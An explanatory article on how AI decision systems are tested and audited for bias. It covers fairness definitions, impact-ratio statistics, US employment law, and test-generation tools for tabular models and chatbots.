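# Testing AI systems for bias: generating test cases and using third-party audits

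## What bias tests and bias audits measure

A bias test checks whether an AI system treats people differently because of race, sex, age or another trait that should not affect the outcome. A bias audit examines the same question more fully, usually for a system already in use, and ends in a report. These systems score, rank or advise people. Employers use them to sort job applicants, lenders to judge credit, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers rely on algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and some applications never reach a human reader.

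Nobody can test for bias without first deciding what would count as fair, and the available definitions disagree with one another.

### Two kinds of fairness

A *protected attribute* is a trait such as race, sex or age on which the law or the tester forbids unequal treatment. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers on the subject, explains that deleting a protected attribute from the data is not enough because other inputs correlate with it. A *proxy* is an input that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected attribute. On a résumé, a first name can be a proxy for race, and a line about playing softball can be a proxy for sex.

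*Individual fairness* requires that people alike in every relevant respect get the same decision. *Group fairness* requires that a chosen statistic, such as the share of applicants approved, be similar across groups. A system can easily meet either requirement and fail the other.

Suppose a lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants and knows only their sex and income. Sixty of the men and 40 of the women earn more than $40,000. If the lender approves everyone above $40,000, changing the sex on an application never changes the decision, so the rule satisfies individual fairness, at least if only income is relevant. But the lender approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. If the lender instead approves the 50 highest earners of each sex, the approval rates are equal, but the income cut-off has to be higher for men than for women, perhaps $44,000 against $36,000. The lender would then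 approve a woman earning $40,000 and reject a man with the same income. Their applications form a *discriminatory instance*, which is a pair of inputs that differ only in a protected attribute and receive different decisions.

Each kind of fairness also comes in several versions. For individual fairness, the versions differ in what they hold fixed. The simple test changes only the protected attribute. A more demanding test, which Chen and colleagues list as counterfactual fairness, also changes whatever the attribute has caused. If a male applicant would have earned less as a woman, this test compares him with a woman on the lower income, and the lender's first rule might fail after all. To make that comparison, the tester needs to know how sex affects income. The simple test doesn't require this knowledge, so it is much easier to run.

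Definitions of group fairness differ in which statistic they require to be equal across groups. Statistical parity compares approval rates. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who deserve approval, here the borrowers who would repay. Equalized odds adds the same comparison among people who would default. Suppose everyone above $40,000 would repay and everyone else would default. The first rule then approves exactly the borrowers who would repay, so it meets equalized odds but fails statistical parity. The second rule meets statistical parity but fails equal opportunity, because it approves only 50 of the 60 men who would repay (83%) and all 40 of the women who would. It also lends to ten women who would default. Because the two groups repay at different rates, no rule could meet both statistical parity and equalized odds here without making mistakes. A report that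 a system "passed a fairness test" therefore means little unless the reader knows which statistic was tested.

Equal group rates can also hide unequal treatment that is harder to see than separate cut-offs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group on one input and penalizes it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the totals. This does not help the individuals whom either bias disadvantages.

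### Selection rates, impact ratios and significance

Most audits of hiring software measure group fairness, and the arithmetic is short. A group's *selection rate* $s_g$ is the share of its applicants whom the system selects or recommends. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, $g'$:

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{g'}}$$

If a system selects 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.39 / 0.50 = 0.78.

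That gap could be luck. To judge whether it is, Bommasani and colleagues use a two-sample pooled-proportion z-test, which compares the gap with the variation that chance alone would produce. If the system selects $k_g$ of the $n_g$ applicants in one group and $k_{g'}$ of the $n_{g'}$ in the other, the first step is to pool the groups and find the overall selection rate:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{k_g + k_{g'}}{n_g + n_{g'}}$$

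The second step puts a number on the chance variation, called the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\bar{s}\,(1-\bar{s}) \cdot \frac{n_g + n_{g'}}{n_g \, n_{g'}}}$$

The last step divides the gap by the standard error, written here so that a shortfall comes out positive:

$$z_g = \frac{s_{g'} - s_g}{\text{SE}}$$

The usual cut-off is 1.96. If the system selected both groups at the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty.

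For the 100 men and 100 women, the pooled rate is 0.445, the standard error is about 0.070, and z is 0.11 / 0.070, or about 1.6, so the gap is not statistically significant. If every count were ten times larger, the ratio would still be 0.78, but z would be about 4.9, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. At these selection rates, the gap becomes statistically significant once each group has roughly 160 applicants. The table adds three other invented cases.

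| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| 50 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 0.78 | 1.6 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 390 of 1,000 | 0.78 | 4.9 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.1 |
| 98 of 100 | 81 of 100 | 0.83 | 3.9 |

The first row has the worst ratio and the weakest evidence. It illustrates Ferrara's criticism that fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. The problem gets worse when auditors divide people by race, sex and age together, because each division makes the groups smaller. The last row shows a different weakness, because the ratio is still above 0.8 even though the system rejects 2% of the men and 19% of the women. If the system selects more than 80% of a group, that group's ratio can never fall below 0.8, however few people the system rejects from the other group.

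### The four-fifths rule and the law

The figure of 0.8 comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other US agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines' *four-fifths rule*, as it appears in the federal code (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of *adverse impact*. Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not it is intended.

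The four-fifths rule allows exceptions in both directions. Gaps too small to violate it can still count as adverse impact if they are significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. Larger gaps may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not significant, or if special recruiting brought in an unusual pool of applicants. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at results from the same procedure elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues apply a stricter test for adverse impact, requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96. Only the third row of the table meets both conditions, though the fourth and fifth rows could arguably count as adverse impact under the Guidelines.

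The Guidelines also cover less than the rule's popularity suggests. They apply to race, sex and ethnic group, but not to age or disability. The agencies look first at the whole selection process for a job, and if that shows no adverse impact, they usually take no action over its parts. A screening algorithm is one of those parts, so the ratio an auditor computes from its recommendations may not be the one an enforcement agency would start from.

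Adverse impact, even when clear, does not by itself establish illegal discrimination. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, a claim based on unequal results has three steps. The person complaining must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact. A ratio of 0.78 is evidence only on the first step. A good ratio does not clear an employer either. An employer that used separate cut-offs for men and women could reach a ratio of 1.0 while treating individuals differently because of sex, which Title VII forbids outright.

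The federal government is now moving away from the Guidelines. The account of the three steps above follows the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June 9 opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers. The opinion concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent, and so push employers toward decisions based on race. It would make the second step easy for employers, who would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The opinion did not amend Title VII or end claims by private parties or under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule rescinding its Guidelines in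 November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, though other agencies' use of them would not change, according to the same article. The proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Auditors will still compute impact ratios, because New York City's audit law requires them independently of the federal Guidelines.

### The paired test

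Selection rates describe groups. The standard method for catching unequal treatment of individuals came out of civil rights work and is older than AI systems. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces it to American civic organizations that worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document discrimination. In the 1970s, the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which real people went through the process of seeking a home so that researchers could compare the treatment of Black and white testers, though even carefully matched testers differed in more than race.

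Correspondence studies reduce that problem by using written applications instead of people. Researchers send employers fictitious applications that systematically vary one signal, often a name that suggests the applicant's race or sex, and count the replies. Kline and colleagues ran the largest such study that Bommasani and colleagues know of, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms.

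Why so many? A human recruiter might answer one of two identical applications and overlook the other, so a single mismatched pair proves almost nothing. The z-test gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose half the applications carried each kind of name and a quarter drew a reply. Across all 83,000, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points would be significant. Within one firm, which received about 770 applications on average, it would take a gap of about 6 points. (These are rough figures, since the formula treats every application as independent.)

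The method is far easier to use on software, because a tester can change exactly one field and run the same application again. If the system is deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), one pair with different decisions is enough to show that the changed field made the difference. A single pair is weaker evidence for chatbots whose answers vary from one run to the next. The tester also doesn't need to judge who deserved the job, only whether the two outputs match.

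Bias tests of AI systems share some limits with older discrimination studies. A name may signal class or age as well as race, and a paired test measures discrimination only at the stage where the researcher applies it. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 showed substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview. When employers use algorithms, a researcher running a correspondence study also cannot tell whether a recruiter or a program rejected an applicant.

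### What each tool can answer, and who uses it

Testers of AI systems have automated the paired test. Their programs generate thousands of artificial applicants, often with search algorithms that target likely failures, and check whether the decision changes within each pair. The results show that unequal treatment *can* occur, but not how often it occurs in real life, because the applicants are invented and the search favors cases likely to fail. A thousand discriminatory instances might all involve combinations of age, income and occupation that no actual applicant has.

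Audits of real decisions show how often each outcome occurs in practice. The auditor counts what happened to the people who actually applied, without manipulating anything, so the count doesn't show what caused the outcomes. For the lender above, an audit of approval rates would flag only the first rule, and a paired test would flag only the second. Both methods are needed to learn whether a system treats like people alike and how its decisions fall across groups.

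Readers cannot reliably tell from the word "audit" which kind was done. In the social sciences an audit study is by definition an experiment, but Vecchione and colleagues found people applying the term to almost any empirical study of an algorithm. The word is just as vague about who did the examining, which affects how far the result can be trusted. The company that builds or uses a system can test it internally, with full access but a strong interest in a favorable result. It can commission outsiders, who have some distance from the company but depend on it for payment and often for data. Outsiders can also examine the system on their own initiative, usually with less access but no obligation to the company. A *third-party audit* is an examination by someone who neither built, sells nor uses the system. The term covers both commissioned and uncommissioned work, so it does not by itself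 establish that the examiner was independent.

The hiring vendor pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games, has been studied in three ways. Its own researchers published selection rates for its models. External researchers inspected seven models in a study that pymetrics funded. Bommasani and colleagues then analysed about four million applications under an agreement that gave pymetrics no power to edit, restrict or veto the research, though they had to sign non-disclosure terms covering proprietary information.

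## Generating test cases for systems that decide from records

Credit models, income predictors and many hiring tools take as input one row of a table, with values such as a person's age, income and years in the job. A paired test on such a model only requires running it twice, but choosing which applicants to test is hard, because a model can treat men and women alike for almost every combination of these values and still reject only the women for a few combinations.

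### Why testers cannot try every input

Suppose a lender's table has ten attributes: sex (2 values), race (5), age (60), education (16), occupation (14), marital status (7), housing (3), weekly hours (80), income (100 bands) and loan size (100 bands). These combine into about 2.26 trillion possible applicants. At a thousand decisions a second, testing them all would take about 72 years, and adding an eleventh attribute with ten values would increase that to more than 700 years.

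Coarser bands, with six for age, five for hours and ten each for income and loan size, shrink the table to 141 million combinations, which the same machine would finish in under two days. But one value then represents a whole band, so the test could miss a model that treats the sexes differently only between $39,000 and $41,000.

### Random sampling

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination*, settled for an estimate. Their tool, Themis, draws an applicant at random from all valid combinations, runs the model, and then runs every variant that differs only in the protected attribute. If any variant gets a different decision, Themis has found a discriminatory instance. The score it reports is $p$, the share of random applicants for whom this happens. After $r$ applicants, the margin of error is

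$$\text{error} = z^* \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}}$$

where $z^*$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. Sampling stops when the error falls below a limit that the tester has chosen.

This formula does not depend on the size of the table. For 99% confidence and a margin of error of five percentage points, the test needs at most about 660 applicants (when $p = 0.5$), whether the table has a million combinations or two trillion.

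Themis saves further runs when the tester checks many sets of attributes. If changing race flips the decision for 30% of applicants, then allowing race, sex or both to change must flip it for at least 30%. Once one attribute exceeds the tester's threshold, Themis can skip every larger set that contains it. This shortcut reduced the number of tests by a factor of 148 on average, ranging from 1.2 to 735 depending on the system.

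Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 versions of eight financial decision systems, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. One of those 12, a decision tree trained to be fair to both sexes, predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. It predicted high incomes for men and women at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart. But changing sex alone flipped the prediction for 11.3% of random inputs, and changing race flipped it for 38.4%.

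Random sampling works poorly when discriminatory instances are rare. If they affect one possible applicant in a thousand, 660 draws have slightly less than an even chance of including one. The formula also fails when the sample contains no such instances, because $p$ and the computed error are then both zero, and Themis stops as soon as it has drawn its minimum sample. The tester then needs a different bound. Finding nothing in $n$ random draws rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above roughly $3/n$. For 660 draws that is 0.45%, so up to ten billion combinations in the lender's table could still be discriminatory.

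### Searching around each find

Discriminatory instances tend to lie close together, because a small change to an applicant usually changes a model's score only a little. If a model approves a man on $40,000 and rejects an otherwise identical woman, it may well do the same at $41,000. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) introduced Aequitas, a tool based on this idea. Aequitas begins with a global search, which samples inputs at random, as Themis does. A local search then starts from each discriminatory instance found and repeatedly raises or lowers one unprotected attribute by one unit.

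The most effective of Aequitas's three versions starts out equally likely to change any unprotected attribute, in either direction. Whenever a change yields another discriminatory instance, the program becomes slightly more likely to choose that attribute and that direction again.

Udeshi and colleagues tried this on six models that predict income from US census records, with sex as the protected attribute. For a neural network, 0.35% of random inputs were discriminatory, compared with 2.9% of the inputs that Aequitas generated. The time to collect 10,000 instances fell from 6,157 seconds to 208. The largest increase in the discriminatory share, from 3.45% to 70.3%, was for a support vector machine (a model that draws a boundary between two classes) designed to be fair. The 70.3% applies only to the inputs Aequitas generated. Across all possible inputs, the model's rate was about 3.9%, still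 more than ten times the 0.33% of an ordinary support vector machine.

Aequitas still relies on chance to find its starting points. It also uses the same probabilities for every applicant, although debts may decide one application and income another.

Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, addressed both problems by adapting symbolic execution, a technique for testing ordinary software. A symbolic execution tool records which if-conditions an input satisfies as a program runs. It then reverses one condition, and a solver (a program that finds values satisfying a list of constraints) computes an input that meets the new set of conditions. Each test therefore follows a path through the program that no earlier test took.

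A neural network has no readable if-conditions, so this method, usually called symbolic generation, has to create some. It runs the model on many slight variations of one applicant, then fits a small decision tree that imitates its decisions on similar applicants. Suppose the tree rejects anyone with "income under $40,000 and less than three years in the job". Reversing the second condition gives "income under $40,000 and three years or more", and the solver generates an applicant who meets both conditions.

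The method sorts the training data into four clusters and draws starting points from each in turn, which spreads the search out. After it finds a discriminatory instance, it reverses only the conditions in which the tree has low confidence, since reversing these is least likely to disturb whatever produced the unequal treatment.

Agarwal and colleagues report 3.72 times as many successful tests as Themis, the best technique at the time. The models they tested were logistic regressions, though, which a small decision tree can approximate fairly well. Neural networks are harder to approximate, and fitting a new tree for each applicant is slow.

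### Following the gradient

For neural networks, testers can work out with less computation which way to change the attributes by using the *gradient*. This is a list of numbers, one per attribute, showing how fast the output changes as that attribute increases. Standard deep-learning libraries compute it in a single backward pass through the network, but this requires access to the network itself, which testers call *white-box access*. With *black-box access*, testers can only send inputs and see outputs.

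Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, describe a gradient search called ADF, which dates from 2020. It borrows from adversarial attacks, which use the gradient to find small changes that make a classifier go wrong. An attack pushes one input over the line between two decisions. ADF has to move a pair of applicants until the line runs between them, so it uses both their gradients:

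```
GLOBAL SEARCH
for each starting applicant x from the training data:
    repeat up to 10 times:
        if changing only the protected attribute flips the decision on x:
            save x and go to the next starting applicant
        x' = the variant of x, differing only in the protected attribute,
             whose output is furthest from that of x
        g  = gradient of the loss at x
        g' = gradient of the loss at x'
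        for each unprotected attribute a:
            if g[a] and g'[a] have the same sign:
                move x[a] one unit in that direction
        bring any value outside its valid range back inside

LOCAL SEARCH
for each saved applicant x:
    repeat up to 1,000 times:
        pick an unprotected attribute, favouring small gradients
        move it one unit up or down at random, within its valid range
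        if changing only the protected attribute flips the decision on x:
            save this version of x too
```

The loss measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer, so raising the loss pushes an applicant toward the opposite decision.

An invented lender shows the search at work. The lender approves scores of 5 or more, and computes them as

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{income} + 0.3 \times \text{years in job} - 0.4 \times \text{debts} \pm 0.2 \times \text{children}$$

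with income in units of $5,000. The last sign is plus for men and minus for women. An applicant named Ana earns $30,000, has spent four years in her job, and has four debts and two children. She scores 2.2, and a man with the same record scores 3.0. The lender rejects both, so they are not yet a discriminatory instance. Suppose rejection is also the correct answer in the training data, so that raising the loss means raising the score. The gradients of the score then give the direction of each step:

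| Attribute | Gradient for a woman | Gradient for a man | Change at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.5 | +0.5 | up $5,000 |
| Years in job | +0.3 | +0.3 | up 1 |
| Debts | −0.4 | −0.4 | down 1 |
| Children | −0.2 | +0.2 | none, because the signs differ |

Two steps are enough:

| | Income | Years | Debts | Children | Score as a woman | Score as a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $30,000 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.2 (reject) | 3.0 (reject) |
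| Step 1 | $35,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.4 (reject) | 4.2 (reject) |
| Step 2 | $40,000 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4.6 (reject) | 5.4 (approve) |

Changing only the sex on the last application now changes the decision. A real network's gradients vary from input to input, so ADF recalculates them before every step.

The local search then changes the number of children most often, because that attribute has the smallest gradients and changing it is least likely to move either score across the cutoff. ADF would pick it 39% of the time. The scores are 4.8 and 5.2 with one child, and 4.4 and 5.6 with three, so both changes give new discriminatory instances.

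The search can fail with the same lender. If Ana had started with three debts instead of four, the second step would have raised the woman's score to 5.0 and the man's to 5.8, and both would have crossed the line together. The rule about signs isn't ideal here either, because ADF left the number of children unchanged even though adding a child would have widened the gap between the two scores. Keeping each value within its valid range also doesn't guarantee a plausible person. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a step treats the code for an applicant's native country as a quantity and changes it from a missing-value code to country number 39.

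They tested ADF on six-layer neural networks and three public datasets: US census income (32,561 people, 13 attributes), German credit (600 people, 20 attributes) and a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign (about 45,000 customers, 16 attributes). On average, 40.9% of the distinct inputs that ADF generated were discriminatory, compared with 18.2% for Aequitas. On the census data, with sex as the protected attribute, ADF took 79 seconds to collect 1,000 instances, Aequitas took 158 seconds and symbolic generation took 2,128 seconds.

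In a longer run on the same data, ADF found 47,644 instances, about 16 times as many as the 2,930 Aequitas found. Most of that advantage came from the global search, where 1,000 attempts gave ADF 334 instances to search around and Aequitas only 37. Among the distinct inputs each tool then generated, ADF's success rate was only about twice as high.

Later work made the gradient search faster. Zhang and Zhang introduced EIDIG in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (2021). It uses momentum, carrying part of each global step's direction into the next, and recalculates the gradient less often during the local search. They report that it found 19% more discriminatory instances than the best earlier method, at about 2.2 times the speed. The gradient can still shrink to almost nothing in parts of a network, which leaves the search without a direction. *NeuronFair* (2021)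 reduces this problem by using particular "biased" neurons to guide the search, and on average needed 79% of EIDIG's time and 49% of ADF's. All of these searches depend on the instances they find first, and *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (2022) concentrates on producing better ones.

### Searching without gradients

An outside tester rarely has access to the network's internals, and some models, such as random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees), have no usable gradient. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) presents ExpGA, which was designed for these cases. It needs only the probability that the model assigns to each decision.

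ExpGA first runs an explanation program, which ranks the attributes by their influence on each applicant's result. The roughly one in five applicants for whom the protected attribute ranks highest become the starting population. A genetic algorithm then generates new applicants from them. If sex is under test, each applicant's fitness is the difference between the probabilities that the model gives to the male and female versions of that applicant. Fitter applicants are more likely to enter the next generation. Pairs then swap a run of attributes, and each unprotected attribute has a 5% chance of changing at random. After every generation, ExpGA checks all the applicants for discriminatory instances.

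Fitness measures the gap directly, so ExpGA would tend to favour applicants to the invented lender who have many children, the attribute that ADF's global search ignored. ExpGA's success comes mostly from the breeding. When Fan and colleagues replaced it with random changes, no success rate exceeded 6%.

They gave each method an hour on each dataset. These are the results for the census data, again with sex as the protected attribute:

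| Method | Inputs checked (neural network) | Instances found | Success rate | Instances found (random forest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGA | 491,323 | 141,049 | 28.7% | 156,259 |
| ADF | 116,119 | 24,974 | 21.5% | cannot run |
| Aequitas | 85,629 | 1,797 | 2.1% | 1,210 |
| Symbolic generation | 7,070 | 871 | 12.3% | 595 |

ExpGA leads mostly in the number of discriminatory instances it finds. On the bank data, with age as the protected attribute, symbolic generation had a higher success rate on the neural network (68.6% against 57.9%) but found 2,592 instances, compared with 27,099 for ExpGA.

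Speeds from different papers are not directly comparable. Aequitas took two seconds per instance in this experiment and 0.16 seconds in the ADF experiment, on the same dataset and protected attribute, but the two experiments used different networks and machines. Aequitas also finds fewer new instances per starting point as it runs, which probably lowers its average speed more over an hour than in a short run to 1,000 instances. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

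A second solution is to estimate the gradient from outside. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, keep EIDIG's search but replace the true gradient with

$$\tilde{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

Here $f$ is the model's output probability, $h$ is a small number, and $x + h e_i$ is the applicant with attribute $i$ raised by $h$. The same arithmetic works on the invented lender's score. Raising Ana's debts from 4 to 4.001 lowers her score by 0.0004, and dividing that change by 0.001 gives −0.4, the true gradient for debts. With ten attributes, the method takes 11 queries per applicant, one for the original and one for each change.

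Wang and colleagues found MAFT about as effective as EIDIG across 14 tests on seven datasets. MAFT found 14.7 times as many instances as Aequitas and was 32.6 times as fast as symbolic generation, but the researchers did not compare it with ExpGA. A system behind an ordinary application form would also be harder to test this way, because the form may not accept a value like 4.001 debts or may show only the decision.

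### Proving that no instance exists

All these searches can find discrimination in a model, but finding none does not show that the model is free of it. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, present PyFair, which can sometimes determine whether a model discriminates.

PyFair combines two copies of the network into one. Both copies receive the same unprotected attributes, but each has its own input for the protected ones. A final node outputs 1 if the copies reach different decisions and 0 if they agree. The original network has a discriminatory instance exactly when some input makes the combined network output 1, so PyFair can search over single inputs instead of pairs.

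PyFair's search resembles symbolic generation, except that its conditions come from the network itself rather than an imitation of it. A common type of neuron passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. PyFair runs an actual applicant through the network and records which of the two each neuron did as an algebraic condition. It then reverses a condition and has a solver look for an applicant who fits the new set. If the solver works through every possible pattern and none makes the final node output 1, the network has no discriminatory instance. This result holds for the mathematical version of the network and the range of inputs that the tester gave the solver.

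The number of patterns makes this difficult. Fifty neurons with two states each allow up to $2^{50}$ patterns, about a quadrillion, and the second copy squares that number. Many patterns are impossible, but the solver may have to prove that they are.

Huang and colleagues first searched one applicant at a time, without the second copy, and found discriminatory instances in 23 of 25 benchmark networks. Fairify, an earlier verification tool, found them in 19. Four of the 23 were bank-marketing networks in which 100 rounds of random checks, each on 100 customer records, had found no age discrimination. Instances in those networks are presumably rare among real customers, and finding one of them took ten hours of computing.

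Proofs were harder to obtain. Huang and colleagues made five of the benchmark networks certain to pass by setting every connection from the age input to zero. PyFair proved two of them fair, one in 40 seconds and the other with two seconds left of the half-hour limit, and ran out of time on the remaining three. These networks were already known to ignore age, so the results confirm that the method works but don't yet show that it can prove a network fair when its fairness is in doubt. Even a successful proof covers only direct use of the protected attribute, not the use of proxies.

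*Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the search for discriminatory instances to models that learn from links between records as well as from the records themselves. *FairLint-DL* (2026) runs a white-box search inside the code editor, so programmers can find these instances while they are still developing the model.

### Choosing a method

Access rules out most of the options before cost comes into it.

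| What the tester has | Suitable methods | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | Themis, Aequitas | Rare instances are hard to find |
| Decisions with probabilities | ExpGA, MAFT | Large number of queries |
| The neural network itself | ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair | No use on models without gradients |
| A small neural network and hours of computing time | PyFair | Patterns multiply with network size |

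Symbolic generation should also work when a tester can see only the system's decisions, because its tree only has to copy them. But it is so slow that a tester who can see probabilities or gradients has little reason to choose it.

The number of queries a tester can make matters as much as computing time. A company testing its own model can run half a million applicants through it in an hour, but an outsider who pays per query or is cut off after a few thousand cannot. For a two-valued attribute such as sex, 660 random pairs take 1,320 queries and give an estimate with a known margin of error. With ten attributes, MAFT would use the same number of queries on about 60 steps, enough for six starting applicants if each takes the full ten steps. Published success rates can also understate how many queries a method needs. Fan and colleagues, for instance, counted only the inputs they checked for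 discrimination, not the queries used for explanations.

The effect of model size is harder to judge from these experiments, because the ADF and ExpGA comparisons on tabular data use at most 20 attributes and networks of five or six layers. Gradient-based methods should scale well, since one backward pass covers every attribute, whereas MAFT needs an extra query for each.

The choice also depends on how the tester will use the instances. A developer who plans to retrain the model on them needs thousands of varied ones, and a directed search is the only practical source. A single instance is enough to refute a company's claim that its model ignores sex. Someone who wants to know how often the model discriminates should sample at random, ideally from real applications, which Themis also accepts.

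## Generating test prompts for language models

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and many newer résumé screeners, takes ordinary text as input and usually returns text. Most of the search methods for records don't work on it. The lender's ten attributes gave about two trillion combinations, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10^{400}$ possible prompts of 100 words, nearly all of them gibberish. A tester also can't move a word up or down by one unit, as ADF does with an income.

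The protected attribute is also harder to isolate, because a prompt has no separate field for it. A user may state it outright or only imply it with a first name, a pronoun or a mention of a husband. A tester who changes Emily to Greg at the top of an application also has to change every "she" further down.

The output is the hardest part to deal with, because two good replies to a request for career advice may share hardly any words, and the same model may give both to the same prompt. Since no answer key exists, testers rely on a *metamorphic relation*, a rule for how the output should behave when the input changes in a given way. The paired test uses the simplest such rule, that the decision should stay the same when the applicant's sex changes. With free text, the tester also has to decide whether "the same" means an equal score, an equal recommendation or merely an equally helpful tone.

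### Templates and grammars

Early tests of language software filled in blanks in fixed sentences. *ASTRAEA* (Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2022) instead generated sentences from a grammar, a set of rules for which phrases may follow which. One rule might allow any occupation, then "feels", then any emotion. With 20 occupations and ten emotions, that rule yields 200 sentences and 1,900 pairs that differ only in the occupation.

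One of ASTRAEA's pairs was "The CEO feels enraged" and "The cleaner feels enraged". Google's sentiment analysis service, which rates the emotion in a text, gave the CEO's sentence a negative score (−0.7) and the cleaner's a positive one (+0.6). ASTRAEA counts a violation when the two labels differ or, for numerical outputs, when the gap exceeds the tester's threshold. It then identifies words that are unusually common in violations and uses them more often, which raised the violation rate by a factor of 1.6. Across 18 systems, it found about 102,000 violations in 573,000 tests, or 18%.

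Testers sometimes have to decide whether equal outputs are the right standard. BERT, an early language model, filled the gap in "The doctor took a plane to ___ hometown" with "his" at 70.0% confidence and "her" at 17.9%. When the sentence was about a nurse, the figures nearly reversed. For doctors, a tester could expect an even split or one that matches the US workforce, where about 44% of doctors were women. BERT's output was far from both, so it would fall short of either standard.

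Soremekun and colleagues also surveyed 205 people, who found the generated sentences 81% as meaningful as sentences written by humans. But few people would type such sentences into a chatbot, and the systems tested returned a label or a single word, which is much easier to compare than a paragraph.

### Questions built from lists

*BiasAsker* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested chatbots by asking them directly about stereotypes. It formed the questions by combining 841 social groups from existing datasets with 8,110 biased properties from annotated social media posts. Pairing every group with every property would give 6.8 million combinations.

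A harmless question of this type is "Who is more punctual, young people or old people?" If the chatbot picks one, BiasAsker records *absolute bias*, meaning the answer directly ranks one group above another. BiasAsker also asks about each group separately. If a chatbot agrees three times out of three that young people are punctual but only once out of three that old people are, it shows *relative bias*, even though it never compared them. The program scores the answers by checking whether they affirm the statement, choose a group or offer an explanation.

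Wan and colleagues tested eight commercial chatbots and two research models. On average, the systems gave biased answers to 20% of the questions, and the highest rate was 32.83%.

These percentages measure something different from the paired test. A model that declines every comparison between groups gets a perfect score but might still write weaker reference letters for women. Users ask chatbots for such letters much more often than they ask them to rank age groups by punctuality.

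### Rewording the question

A model may decline a question in one form and answer it in another. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (Salimian, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with six metamorphic relations, which are rules for rewording a question while keeping its meaning. Four of them put a sentence of context in front of the question. One reverses the property, so that "more punctual" becomes "less often late". The last swaps the order of the groups, since a fair model should treat "young people or old people" exactly like "old people or young people".

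They drew 385 questions at random from BiasAsker's 8,978, covering seven kinds of protected group: ability, age, body, gender, race, religion and profession. Six models answered every version three times. GPT-4o-mini, one of the six, labelled each answer as biased or not, and the majority label counted. People agreed with 96.7% of the 420 labels they checked, though automated judges also make systematic errors, which the next section covers. The final score, *bias resiliency*, is the percentage of questions that drew no biased answer.

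| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions (average of six relations) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 53.6% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.4% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.1% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 56.4% | 54.7% |

Salimian and colleagues summarize this as up to 14% more hidden bias than existing tools reveal. The existing tool is BiasAsker with its original wording, and the 14% is the relative fall in GPT-3.5-Turbo's share of unbiased answers, from 64.4% to 55.0%. The change looks larger when measured by the number of biased answers, which rose 26%, from 137 to about 173 of the 385. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the effect may not hold for current ones.

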